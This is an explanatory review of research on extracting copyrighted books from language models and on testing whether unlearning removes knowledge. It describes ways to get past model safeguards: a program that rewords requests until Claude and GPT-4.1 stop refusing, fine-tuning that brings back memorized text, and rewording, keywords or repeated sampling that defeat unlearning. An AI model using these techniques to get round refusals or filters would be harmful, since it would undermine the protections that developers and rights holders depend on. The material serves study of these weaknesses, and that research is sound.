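Cooper and colleagues extracted the Harry Potter novel from a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained to act as a chatbot. They ran the model themselves, so they could use beam search, a procedure that tracks several possible continuations and picks the most likely one overall. Users of a commercial chatbot can't do this. The standard test also works poorly on chatbots because they have learned to reply to a message instead of continuing it, so a chatbot can fail the test even if its weights contain the whole book.

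### Thirteen books and four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to commercial models. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States. They chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily.

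The researchers gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If it did, they kept asking for more. In the main experiments, they supplied no other text from the book. Gemini and Grok complied with the plain request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a program that varied the request until the model complied.

They scored the output by *near-verbatim recall*, which a program computes in four steps:

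1. It finds the runs of words that the output and the book share, in the same order.
2. It joins neighbouring runs with gaps of at most two words, then discards anything shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, then discards anything shorter than 100 words.
4. It counts the matching words that are left, m, and divides by the number of words in the book, |B|.

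Near-verbatim recall is therefore m / |B|. Words in the gaps do not count towards m. In one passage of *Frankenstein*, the program joined six runs into a block that spans 150 words of the book but counted only the 141 that matched. The program can also miss text that the model writes out of order, so the score is more likely to be too low than too high.

These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

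| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. Grok produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was still about 3,700 words.

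No model continued the opening of Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War* closely enough for the researchers to proceed. The same was true of a fourteenth book, a novel they included as a control because it was published on July 31, 2025, after the training data for all four models ended.

The table does not show which model memorized the most, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each one and report the best run they observed.

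### Why GPT-4.1 scored 4%

GPT-4.1 produced about 3,200 words of the Harry Potter novel, followed by a note that Chapter One had ended, and then refused to continue. In the main experiments, the researchers never got this model past the first chapter of any book. Its score of 4% therefore mainly reflects the point at which it refused.

Ahmed and colleagues then recovered more text by starting again at each chapter, giving GPT-4.1 the chapter's first sentence and retrying when it refused. The model could refuse a request several times and later comply with the identical request. In ChatGPT's own app, the researchers obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they could not do reliably through the API. For the name "David Mayer", by contrast, the app had been more restricted than the API.

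The chapter-by-chapter runs used more of the book's text and many more attempts, so their scores cannot be compared with the main results. But the runs show that GPT-4.1 had memorized text beyond the point where it first refused.

A model can score low without refusing. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* but wrote its own version of the opening scene, with the right characters and much the same events. The experiment cannot show whether the model learned the story without the wording or stored wording that this method failed to extract.

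Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to the four companies on September 9, 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By November 29, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app, but the paper does not connect this with the findings. On December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have since released newer models, and the 2025 results are not a reliable guide to how the newer models behave.

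### Fine-tuning on plot summaries

A customer may fine-tune a commercial model for an ordinary purpose, such as helping novelists with drafts. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) examined whether this could make a model reproduce text from books it had memorized. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the companies' own services, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 through a third-party service.

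The researchers divided books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each in about half as many words. They trained the models to turn a summary back into the original excerpt, given the author's name and the length. Then they gave the models summaries of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data and collected 100 answers for each excerpt.

The researchers tested 81 books by 47 authors. For 15 authors, they fine-tuned the models on other books by the same author. For the other 32, they fine-tuned them only on novels by Haruki Murakami.

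When GPT-4o received the same kind of summaries before any fine-tuning, it wrote scenes that followed the plot in its own words and did not refuse. By the study's measure, its answers covered an average of 7.36% of a book, and no verbatim passage was longer than 26 words.

Average coverage across the three models rose to 35% for the books tested after fine-tuning on the same author's work, and to 49% for those tested after fine-tuning on Murakami's. Liu and colleagues report that their highest results were 85 to 90%, though GPT-4o's coverage of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* was 92%. The longest passage reproduced word for word in a single answer was 467 words, from *The Hunger Games*.

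The two groups contain different books, and the second has more international best-sellers, so the higher average with Murakami does not mean that his novels are better for this purpose. When the researchers replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors in five tests, coverage was almost the same.

Murakami's novels do not contain the text of *Coraline*, so the fine-tuning cannot have taught it to the models. The same reasoning applies to the Qwen models that gave more facts about Tiananmen after general training in honesty. A model might infer or guess a fact, but it will not guess 467 words of a novel, so long exact runs are stronger evidence.

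Fine-tuning did not remove every guardrail. Gemini often returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it was about to recite, which lowered some of its scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that Google must keep copies of these books for its filter. Google must keep some record of them, but a Bloom filter like MemFree's would be enough.

### Coverage of a ten-word book

The percentages above are *book memorization coverage*, a different measure from near-verbatim recall. In the study, a word in the book counts as covered if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in any of the model's answers.

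Suppose the whole book is this ten-word sentence:

> The clerk weighed the salt twice and then wrote nothing.

The prompt contains the summary "A clerk weighs some salt two times but records nothing", and the model gives three answers:

| Answer | Longest match with the book | Words covered |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly the clerk weighed the salt on a brass scale. | the clerk weighed the salt | 1 to 5 |
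| He weighed the salt twice and went home. | weighed the salt twice and | 3 to 7 |
| He then wrote nothing. | then wrote nothing | None (too short) |

Together, the first two answers cover words 1 to 7 of the 10, so the coverage is 70%. No answer contains more than five words of the book in a row. Near-verbatim recall would be zero, because there is no passage of 100 words.

The program also removes matches that also appear in the prompt. If the summary had included the phrase "the clerk weighed the salt", the first match would not count and coverage would fall to 50%. The actual summary contains no five-word run from the book, so the program removes nothing.

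Combining answers can also produce covered stretches longer than anything the model wrote at once. GPT-4o's combined answers covered 3,761 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*, about eight times the longest run in any one answer.

### How much of the coverage is memory

A. Feder Cooper, who worked on both of the extraction studies described above, critiques this study in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. He accepts that the longest runs are genuine extraction and finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a lot of memorized text. But he rejects the coverage percentages, for two main reasons.

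One objection is that five words are too few, because many five-word phrases are common and a model that writes 100 versions of every scene has many chances to produce one. Cooper found that in 24 of the study's 243 results, the reported coverage was 20 to 51% but no run was longer than 20 words.

He also objected that the study did not report how long the matches were. The paper now includes a breakdown that largely supports him. In the tests with Murakami, 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as evidence that the coverage does not come from short, generic matches, but the figure is too small to show that.

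The results are very different for a few books. GPT-4o's answers reproduced 69% of *Coraline* and 44% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* in runs of at least 50 words. These figures are well below the headline numbers but much harder to dispute.

To estimate how much coverage arises by chance, Liu and colleagues compared unrelated books, which covered each other by 0.9% on average. They also scored books against a fine-tuned model's answers about a different book, and coverage averaged 11.1%. Common phrases alone therefore do not explain averages of 35% and 49%.

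The 11.1% is still informative because the fine-tuned models matched the wrong book more than the original GPT-4o had matched the right one. Some of the increase after fine-tuning probably comes from the models writing more like novelists, which would produce more stock phrases.

Cooper's other objection is that the summaries may give away the answer. In the ten-word example, a model that had never been trained on the book could easily produce "the clerk weighed the salt" from a summary about a clerk who weighs salt. The comparison with unrelated books does not test this, because the model was given summaries of the other book. Cooper proposes running the full procedure on books published after the models' training data ended, so that any coverage would have to come from chance or the summary.

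Liu and colleagues found some evidence that the summaries did not supply the models' longer matches. The overlap between a summary and its excerpt had almost no correlation with the longest match the models produced. Of GPT-4o's exact runs longer than 20 words, 40% came from a different part of the book than the summary described, so the summary is unlikely to have supplied those words. Neither finding covers the five-word matches, which remain in doubt.

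### Real novels and synthetic stories

Liu and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning text and tested the models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. In one version they used Virginia Woolf's novels that are in the public domain, and in another they used short stories written by a language model. Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's. The synthetic stories worked much less well:

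| Model | After synthetic stories | After Murakami's novels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% coverage, longest run 18 words | 72.3% coverage, longest run 425 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% coverage, longest run 64 words | 70.8% coverage, longest run 326 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.3% coverage, longest run 90 words | 50.6% coverage, longest run 244 words |

The Woolf result shows that the fine-tuning text does not have to be under copyright. A company that checked its customers' fine-tuning data for copyrighted books would not flag Woolf's.

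The synthetic stories show that practice in expanding summaries does not produce the full effect on its own. Liu and colleagues think the important difference is that the models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels in pretraining, so training on them again reactivated other text from that stage. Cooper suggests that training on real literary prose may simply make a model better at turning a summary into novel-like wording. His explanation could account for many of the short matches, but not for a match of 425 consecutive words from Atwood.

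Liu and colleagues describe the synthetic result as virtually free of long runs. That is true of GPT-4o, whose longest run was no longer than before fine-tuning, but Gemini and DeepSeek produced runs well above the usual 37-word standard. Fine-tuning even on synthetic stories seems to have released some memorized text. The comparison uses only one test book, so it is weak evidence about how much the choice of fine-tuning text matters in general.

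### One model before and after instruction training

OpenAI and Google do not publish the base versions of GPT-4o and Gemini, so outsiders cannot check what those models would have written before their chatbot training. Meta published both versions of Llama 3.1 405B. Liu and colleagues could therefore measure the same books at three stages:

| Stage | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
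| After Meta's instruction training | 10.5 to 24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7 to 80.3% |

The base model also reproduced stretches of up to 2,680 words. The pattern was the same for two French novels, although the Murakami text was in English.

This is the clearest evidence in these studies that later training can hide memorized books without erasing them. Meta's instruction training changed the weights, but it can't have erased most of the text, because training on Murakami's novels brought it back. Someone who tested only Meta's chatbot might have concluded that most of the text was gone. Researchers use the same logic when they retrain models that have supposedly unlearned facts to see whether the facts return.

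Refusals probably explain only part of the drop. Instruction training teaches a model to follow requests, and the original GPT-4o responded to its summaries by writing new prose instead of declining. Llama may likewise have learned to write its own version of a scene when asked for one in an author's style. In either case, the model can still output the book, although it generally doesn't.

The recovery was also incomplete. Instruction training may have erased some of the text, or the fine-tuning may have failed to recover it. The coverage figures are not enough to tell these possibilities apart, and they include short matches at every stage.

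Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reproduce nearly all of a novel when given only its opening, and GPT-4o and Gemini could each write hundreds of consecutive words from several books. In 2023, OpenAI had told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google had made a similar statement. For these books, the companies' distinction between storing a copy and storing numbers makes little practical difference.

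### Famous books and the cost of copying

Researchers have mostly looked for memorization in books they expected models to have memorized. Ahmed and colleagues started from books that another model had memorized, and Liu and colleagues chose prize-winners, best-sellers and books by authors involved in lawsuits against AI companies. Neither study shows how much of a typical book a model has memorized. The 200-book study by Cooper and colleagues is a better guide, and it found that models had usually memorized very little of a book.

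A book's popularity seems to matter a good deal. Across the 81 books, the rank correlation between coverage and the number of Goodreads ratings was 0.70. A model might be able to name the author of an obscure novel such as *The Salt Clerk* but not quote a page of it.

Popular books also appear in more places online. Liu and colleagues searched two huge collections of web text for the longest runs they had extracted. About 61% of the runs were absent if punctuation and capitals had to match, but only 26% if these could differ. Of the 81 books, 80 were in at least one of two well-known collections of pirated books, so those collections are a likely source. Still, if a developer deleted its copy of a novel and retrained, the new model might learn parts of it from websites.

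All three fine-tuned models had high coverage of much the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data. That is plausible, but the models also received the same summaries, and any words from the books that the summaries revealed would have raised all three scores.

Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o answers for all 81 books cost at least $11,500, or roughly $140 a book. The output is fragments mixed with other text, and someone needs the original book both to write the summaries and to put the fragments in order. This makes the method an impractical substitute for buying the book. That objection is weaker against the study by Ahmed and colleagues, who recovered three-quarters of a Harry Potter novel from Gemini, in order, for $2.44.

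The cost of extracting a book affects whether extraction could replace sales, but not whether the model has memorized the book. Cost also does little to prevent accidental copying. A company that fine-tunes a model as a writing assistant pays only for the drafts it wants, and one of them could contain a page from someone else's novel. The user might not recognize the page, especially since the models sometimes recited passages that the prompt had not described.

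## Unlearning tests that a name search can pass

Meta's instruction training hid much of the text that Llama 3.1 405B had memorized, but only as a side effect. Unlearning methods deliberately try to remove particular knowledge. Few researchers can build a retrained reference model for comparison, so most use two sets of test questions. The *forget set* covers what the model should no longer know, and the *retain set* covers what it should still know. A successful method lowers the score on the forget set without affecting the one on the retain set.

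Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* and found that 82% evaluated their methods this way. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, appeared in 31% of the papers.

### Four benchmarks

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Forget questions | What the model should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | The *Harry Potter* books | 300 questions, with answers that GPT-4 scores for familiarity with the books | Common sense and science |
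| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | 20 questions about each author | The other invented authors, real authors and general facts |
| WMDP | Expert knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers | Multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security | General knowledge, including college biology and computer science |
| RWKU | 200 celebrities | Questions in several formats, some designed to get around the unlearning | Facts about related subjects, reasoning and truthfulness |

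TOFU uses questions about fictional authors, whom a model cannot have read about in pretraining. Researchers first fine-tune the model on all 4,000 questions and answers, then try to make it forget some of them. They can also build a retrained reference model with little compute by fine-tuning a fresh copy on only the remaining questions and answers. The other three benchmarks test knowledge from pretraining, for which no such reference model is normally available.

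RWKU names the celebrities the model should forget but does not specify which documents to forget. The model must also keep neighbouring facts, and it is not always clear which facts are about a celebrity and which are neighbouring. None of the methods tested in the RWKU paper did well at both forgetting the celebrities and keeping the neighbouring facts.

The papers that introduced these benchmarks warn against relying on them too heavily. The WMDP paper, for example, cautions that using WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Thaker and colleagues still found several papers that used only WMDP.

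### A search for authors' names

For TOFU, Thaker and colleagues tried leaving the model as it was and adding a filter. The filter searches each question and answer for the full name of any author on the forget list. If it finds one, it replaces the answer with a fixed apology. An earlier version, in Thaker and colleagues' 2024 paper, searched only the answers. These are the shares of forget questions that each version blocked:

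| Authors to forget | Search of answers only | Search of questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 94% | 100% |
| 20 | 92% | 99.7% |

Neither version blocked a single retain question, and the model answered all of those correctly.

The 99.7% reflects one miss in 400 questions. The search looked for the author's full name, but that question and its answer contained only the last name. The earlier version missed more because many TOFU answers don't repeat a name that is already in the question, a gap that the invented filter for Ida Marrow also had.

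The filter did not change the model's weights, so a near-perfect score on these questions does not show that the model forgot anything. The score also depends on TOFU's questions using full names, which real users often leave out.

The 99.7% is a simple count of blocked answers, and TOFU includes stricter measures. One is the *truth ratio*, which compares the probability the model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer:

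R = (average probability of the wrong answers) / (probability of the correct answer)

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. If the model assigns the wrong answers an average probability of 0.02 and the correct one 0.08, R is the ratio of the two, 0.25, which suggests that the model still retains the answer. A higher ratio suggests forgetting. The name filter makes the ratio meaningless because it reduces the probability of any answer containing the name to zero, and the formula then divides by zero.

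TOFU also has a statistical test of whether an unlearned model behaves like the retrained one. Thaker and colleagues accept that their filter would fail it. The retrained model usually makes up an answer about an author who wasn't in its training data, whereas the filter always returns an apology.

Simple guardrails had more mixed results on the other benchmarks. For Who's Harry Potter, the researchers told models to answer as if they had never known the books. This halved the familiarity score of a small Llama 2 model, but also cut its score on a common-sense test from 57.7% to 18.9%. GPT-4 followed the instruction much better, mostly by refusing to answer. A similar instruction had no effect on TOFU.

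WMDP answers are single letters, so an output filter has no keywords to search for. The researchers therefore had a small model judge whether each question belonged in a general college exam. If it didn't, they told the main model to give a random wrong answer. This filter reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 47.5%, while RMU, the best-known unlearning method, reduced it to 31.2%. On chemistry, the filter reduced accuracy from 45.8% to 35.3%, and RMU had no effect.

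### Keywords that disrupt an unlearned model

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, does change the weights. WMDP's creators introduced it together with the benchmark. It trains the model to minimize a loss with two parts:

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

The function h(x) gives the model's activations at one layer for a text x, and h₀(x) gives the original model's activations at that layer. The text x_f comes from the material to forget, and x_r comes from ordinary material. The vector u is a random direction chosen once, c sets how far the activations should move in that direction, and α sets the weight given to the ordinary material.

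Suppose the layer produces only two numbers. For a passage about viruses, the original model produces (2, 1), and the random target c·u is (8, −6). The first part of the loss starts at 6² + 7² = 85, and training reduces it by moving the activations towards the target. The later layers then receive numbers that have little to do with viruses, so the model answers badly. The second part of the loss keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values.

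After this training, the model might react to dangerous subject matter or just to words that often appear in it. Thaker and colleagues tested this by taking questions from the retain set, which the model should still answer, and replacing a wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that occurs often in the material to forget. For example, a question might ask which part of a plant cell carries out photosynthesis and offer the virus as one of four answers. They left out questions containing "not" or "except" because the virus might be a correct answer to those.

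This change should make a question easier, if anything, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. After RMU, accuracy across all subjects fell by about 28 percentage points, to little better than guessing. A version of RMU with extra training for robustness did even worse. The model could still answer the same college biology questions without the virus's name, so it had not lost that knowledge. One keyword disrupted the model even though the guardrail was now in the weights. The experiment used one keyword and one seven-billion-parameter model, so it does not show how many other words would have the same effect.

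The researchers also combined TOFU questions in pairs. One pair asked for the names of an author born in Kazakhstan, whom the model should forget, and an author born in Ghana, whom it should remember. The retrained reference model got the Kazakhstan-born author wrong and the Ghana-born author right. A model trained to refuse forget questions refused both parts. Another method, ECO, answered both correctly, revealing the author it should have forgotten. More often, both methods treated the whole pair as forbidden, which considerably reduced their scores on the retain questions. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget text badly, handled pairs about as well as single questions, although its scores were lower to begin with.

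ECO leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains a classifier to recognize forget questions, then garbles those questions before the model processes them. For WMDP, the classifier learned from the test questions rather than from the documents supplied for unlearning. The testing software put a line before each question that named its subject, such as "college biology". Many retain subjects contained the word "college" and no forget subjects did, so the classifier sorted the questions perfectly by that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, worse than a coin toss. They tested ECO as described in the first version of its paper.

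Their own classifier did no better than chance when they trained it on WMDP's documents, which are scientific articles and look nothing like exam questions. When they trained it on half of the exam questions instead, it reduced biology accuracy on the other half to 31.7%, about the same as RMU.

### Rewording the forgotten questions

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, changed the forget questions instead. They tested RMU and an older method, LLMU, which combines gradient ascent on the forget text with training that keeps the model's other predictions close to the original. They translated the questions, replaced technical terms or rewrote the questions as poems. They also tried *five-shot prompting*, putting five answered questions on a different subject, such as jurisprudence, before the real one.

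These are their results for Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the best score from any of the changes.

| Method and subject | Original model | After unlearning | Best score after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, general biology | 69.6% | 11.7% | 39.6% |
| RMU, general biology | 69.6% | 13.6% | 37.6% |
| LLMU, WMDP biology | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% |
| RMU, WMDP biology | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% |
| LLMU, WMDP computer security | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
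| RMU, WMDP computer security | 46.6% | 6.0% | 16.4% |

The paper emphasizes increases of up to 1,750%. The largest, for LLMU on computer security, raised the score to only 17.8%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. The unlearned models scored so low because they often failed to choose any option, so some of the increase came from getting them to answer. Only the three scores near 40% are good evidence of remaining knowledge, and each is the best of many attempts.

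The accuracy of the answers the models did give is more informative. After LLMU, Llama answered few WMDP biology questions in their original form, but it got 59% of the ones it answered right, compared with 71% for the original model. After RMU, it got 30% right, which is close to guessing. LLMU seems mainly to have stopped the model from answering, while RMU also made its answers worse. The comparison is rough because the questions a model still answers may be easier than the rest.

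Doshi and Stickland conclude that these unlearning methods teach the model a filter, partly because further training on unrelated text restored almost all of its original accuracy.

The script of a question can also affect the result of an unlearning test. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a model that unlearned facts in English. The model met TOFU's standard for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in Devanagari. Unlearning in Hindi carried over even less reliably to the other languages.

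Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, looked for the words in a question that mattered most to the answer. They removed one token at a time and measured how much the probability of the answer changed:

C(xᵢ, y) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without xᵢ, y)

LP is the average log probability of the tokens in answer y given question x. A large positive C means that token xᵢ helped produce the answer. After unlearning, the models tended to stop relying on the tokens that had led them to the right answer.

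The researchers then added a short instruction to focus on those tokens. In one example, an unlearned model answered correctly when told to focus on "How" and "Northern". Across six unlearning methods, these instructions recovered an average of 51% of the forgotten answers about news articles, 31% about the *Harry Potter* books and 54% about WMDP biology.

An outside user would find this hard to repeat, because the researchers used the original model, before unlearning, to identify the important tokens. They also tried different combinations of tokens for each question, although they describe the method as working without multiple trials. Several attempts at a multiple-choice question will produce some right answers by luck, so the WMDP figure probably overstates the remaining knowledge. Luck is much less likely to explain the news and book answers, because those questions had no options.

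### Questions that leave out the name

A test of whether a model has forgotten a person can describe the person instead of naming them. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) give the model one fact about an unnamed person and ask it to pick another fact about the same person from several options. For Ida Marrow, the question might state that the subject wrote *The Salt Clerk*, and the right answer might be that the subject also wrote a memoir. Maharjan and Liu replace pronouns with "the subject" and match the people in the wrong options by sex and approximate age, so that a model can't easily eliminate those options.

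In their main test, they tried to make two models forget Elon Musk. They used only questions that the models had answered correctly beforehand by identifying him, so both started at 100%. After each of three unlearning methods, Qwen3-8B still answered 58 to 69% correctly, and it named Musk in its reasoning on at least 89% of the questions. When one description mentioned the Hyperloop, a transport system that Musk proposed, the model named him and correctly chose Neuralink, one of his companies.

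*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), which trains a model to avoid the answers it is meant to forget, gives the clearest result. On direct questions about Musk, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.311 to 0.112, but the model still answered 65% of the indirect questions correctly. The other two methods reduced the overlap only to 0.272 and 0.282, so they barely passed the direct test.

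Some of the drop on indirect questions also came from general damage to the models. Qwen was supposed to remember other people, but its accuracy on questions about them fell to between 74 and 77%, only 5 to 18 points above its accuracy on Musk. Llama 3 8B scored 35 to 40% on Musk, but its knowledge of other people was also badly damaged.

Maharjan and Liu repeated the NPO test with questions about other people. The model usually named well-known people in its reasoning. It never named obscure ones, but it still chose the right fact 60 to 90% of the time. They conclude that the model linked the two facts without needing the name. That may be right, but some of the correct answers could be plausible guesses, because they did not test a model that had never learned about these people.

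Questions without names are also harder for models that haven't undergone unlearning. GPT-5.4's accuracy on questions about lesser-known actors was about 21 points lower when Maharjan and Liu left out the name. A model that fails a description test may therefore still contain the answer but have trouble identifying the person described.

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, tested a wider range of indirect questions, including aliases, descriptions, partly hidden names and other languages. The original Llama 3.1 8B revealed the target in 64% of these tests. Four versions, each trained with a different existing unlearning method, revealed it in 54, 70, 72 and 75%, so three of them did so more often than the original. One of those three, trained with ReGLU, had named the target in only 1.5% of its answers to the standard questions.

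The researchers' own method reduced the rate to 20%. It finds a pattern of activations associated with the person, adds a component that dampens the pattern, and then trains the model to behave the same way without that component. The training also penalizes the person's name directly. The researchers compared their method with others that weren't designed for such tests, and they don't claim that it deletes the knowledge.

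They also measured how much probability the model gave, in the first ten tokens of an answer, to words associated with the person. One small Llama model never produced the name after unlearning, but it gave those words about three times as much probability as before, an increase that counting names in its answers would not have detected.

### Asking 128 times

Many tests use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. The model then gives the same answer every time, and a supposedly forgotten answer that has become the second most likely never appears. Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so repeating a question can produce different answers. A fact that is unlikely to appear in any one answer may well appear at least once in 128 answers.

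Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, generated 200 answers to each forget question and used them to estimate how often at least one of k answers would be correct. These are some of their results for a small Llama model on TOFU:

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| After NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| After BLUR-NPO, a variant | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
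| After RULE, their own method | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Retrained reference model | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

The last row shows that Reisizadeh and colleagues make too strong a claim when they conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The retrained model was trained without any data on the forgotten authors, yet for 62% of the questions, at least one of its 128 answers was marked correct. With so many attempts, a model can guess an author's genre or a common surname, and the automatic judge may also have marked some wrong answers correct.

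A retrained model can give a correct answer about an article it has not seen. For example, bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel was renumbered 669. The model had not seen the article about the change, but one of its 64 answers gave the new number, presumably because 669 is a natural guess for anyone who knows the old one.

The useful comparison is therefore with the retrained model, not with zero. At 128 answers, the model before unlearning scored 26 points above the retrained model and the NPO model scored 12 points above it, so NPO removed about half the difference. BLUR-NPO scored slightly below the retrained model, so this test provides no evidence that BLUR-NPO left any knowledge behind.

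RULE's 4% is harder to interpret. It is excellent if the aim is to keep answers from users, but a model with no knowledge of the authors should guess right far more often. Someone who gets every question wrong on a long true-or-false quiz probably knows the answers. RULE may have taught the model which answers to avoid or changed how it responds to these questions in some other way, and the outputs are the same in either case.

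Every test of this kind has this problem. If an unlearned model recovers more facts than a model retrained without them would guess, its weights must still hold some of them. If it recovers no more, the result is as inconclusive as a failed extraction. To learn more about the weights, researchers can retrain the unlearned model on separate facts and check whether the forgotten ones return, or compare it with a model trained on filtered data.

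### When only the output matters

If users can reach a model only through its interface, its operator may not need to know what information the weights contain. Thaker and colleagues defend filters for this case. They also point out that once a company has published a model's weights, changing its own copy does not remove the data from copies that people have already downloaded. They argue that unlearning personal data is useful mainly when the company has kept the weights private, which is also when an output filter can work.

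A filter can also protect someone immediately while the company prepares a more thorough change. It can return an honest refusal, whereas the fine-tuned models in the tests more often made things up about the subject they were meant to forget. For example, a model that forgot the facts about Brian Hood might again invent a conviction for him.

Filters become harder to maintain as the list of forbidden subjects grows. When Thaker and colleagues used a small Llama model as the filter for TOFU, it let through 75% of the correct answers to retain questions with two authors on the list, but only 21% with 20. The name search did not have this problem, but it worked so well partly because TOFU's invented authors have distinctive names and its questions almost always include them.

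Thaker and colleagues assume that users don't adapt their questions to earlier answers. If that holds, a benchmark that tests only outputs is a reasonable way to judge a filter, provided its questions resemble what people actually ask. In a later paper, they recommend that researchers state such assumptions. They also recommend using "unlearning" only for removing the influence of particular training data, and "censorship" or "alignment" for blocking a general topic.

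Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that a model's refusals can reveal which people and questions it was trained to forget, even when it no longer gives the answers. If a clinic's chatbot discusses a patient freely but refuses one question about HIV treatment, the refusal suggests what the clinic wanted to hide. A made-up answer would be less noticeable, but it could misstate the patient's health.

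## Retraining tests for hidden knowledge

Further training may distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that has learned to avoid it, even when both give the same answers. For example, two models might both fail to give the birth years of 100 people, one because it never learned them and the other because it was later trained to withhold them. A researcher trains both models on 80 of the birth years and asks for the other 20. The first model still has to guess, but the second may answer correctly because the training has reversed a general habit of withholding birth years. If it does, those 20 birth years must already have been in its weights, since the training didn't include them.

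The same reasoning applied when general honesty training brought out facts about Tiananmen, and when training on Murakami brought out *Coraline*. Deeb and Roger (2024) turned this reasoning into a controlled test of unlearning in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

### What it means to remove a fact

Deeb and Roger consider a fact removed if changing the fact would not have changed the weights, apart from random variation in training. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. In a hypothetical second world, the year is 1949, the training data says so, and developers train a model and unlearn the fact in the same way. If the method removes the fact, nobody can examine the two sets of weights and tell which world each came from better than chance.

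*Mutual information*, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let Y be the answer to the question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. The method has fully removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

With two equally likely years, the mutual information I between the weights and the right year can be anything from 0 to 1 bit. If someone could work out the right year from the weights 90% of the time, the weights would contain at least 0.53 bits about it.

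Retraining tests are stricter than any test of a model's answers. A name filter fails them, and so does training a model never to choose 1948.

The definition makes sense only for facts that can't be inferred from general knowledge. Anyone who knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can rule out most years as its founding date, but not 1949. Nobody can calculate I for a real language model, because that would require training many models in many imaginary worlds. Deeb and Roger instead estimate it by trying to recover the facts.

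### Training on some facts and testing on others

They collect facts that are of no help in guessing one another and split them at random into two sets, T and V. The test then has three steps:

1. Apply the unlearning method to both T and V.
2. Train the unlearned model on T.
3. Ask it about V.

They call this *retraining on T*, or RTT. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them |
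|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into broad subjects that overlap little | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP questions on biology and computer security, without near-duplicates | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of people with randomly generated names | Fine-tuning |

Aggressive filtering to remove near-duplicates from WMDP left 785 of its 3,260 questions. The original set had, for example, two versions of a question about the same program in a 2014 Jeep. If one had landed in T and the other in V, retraining on T would have taught the model the answer to the question in V.

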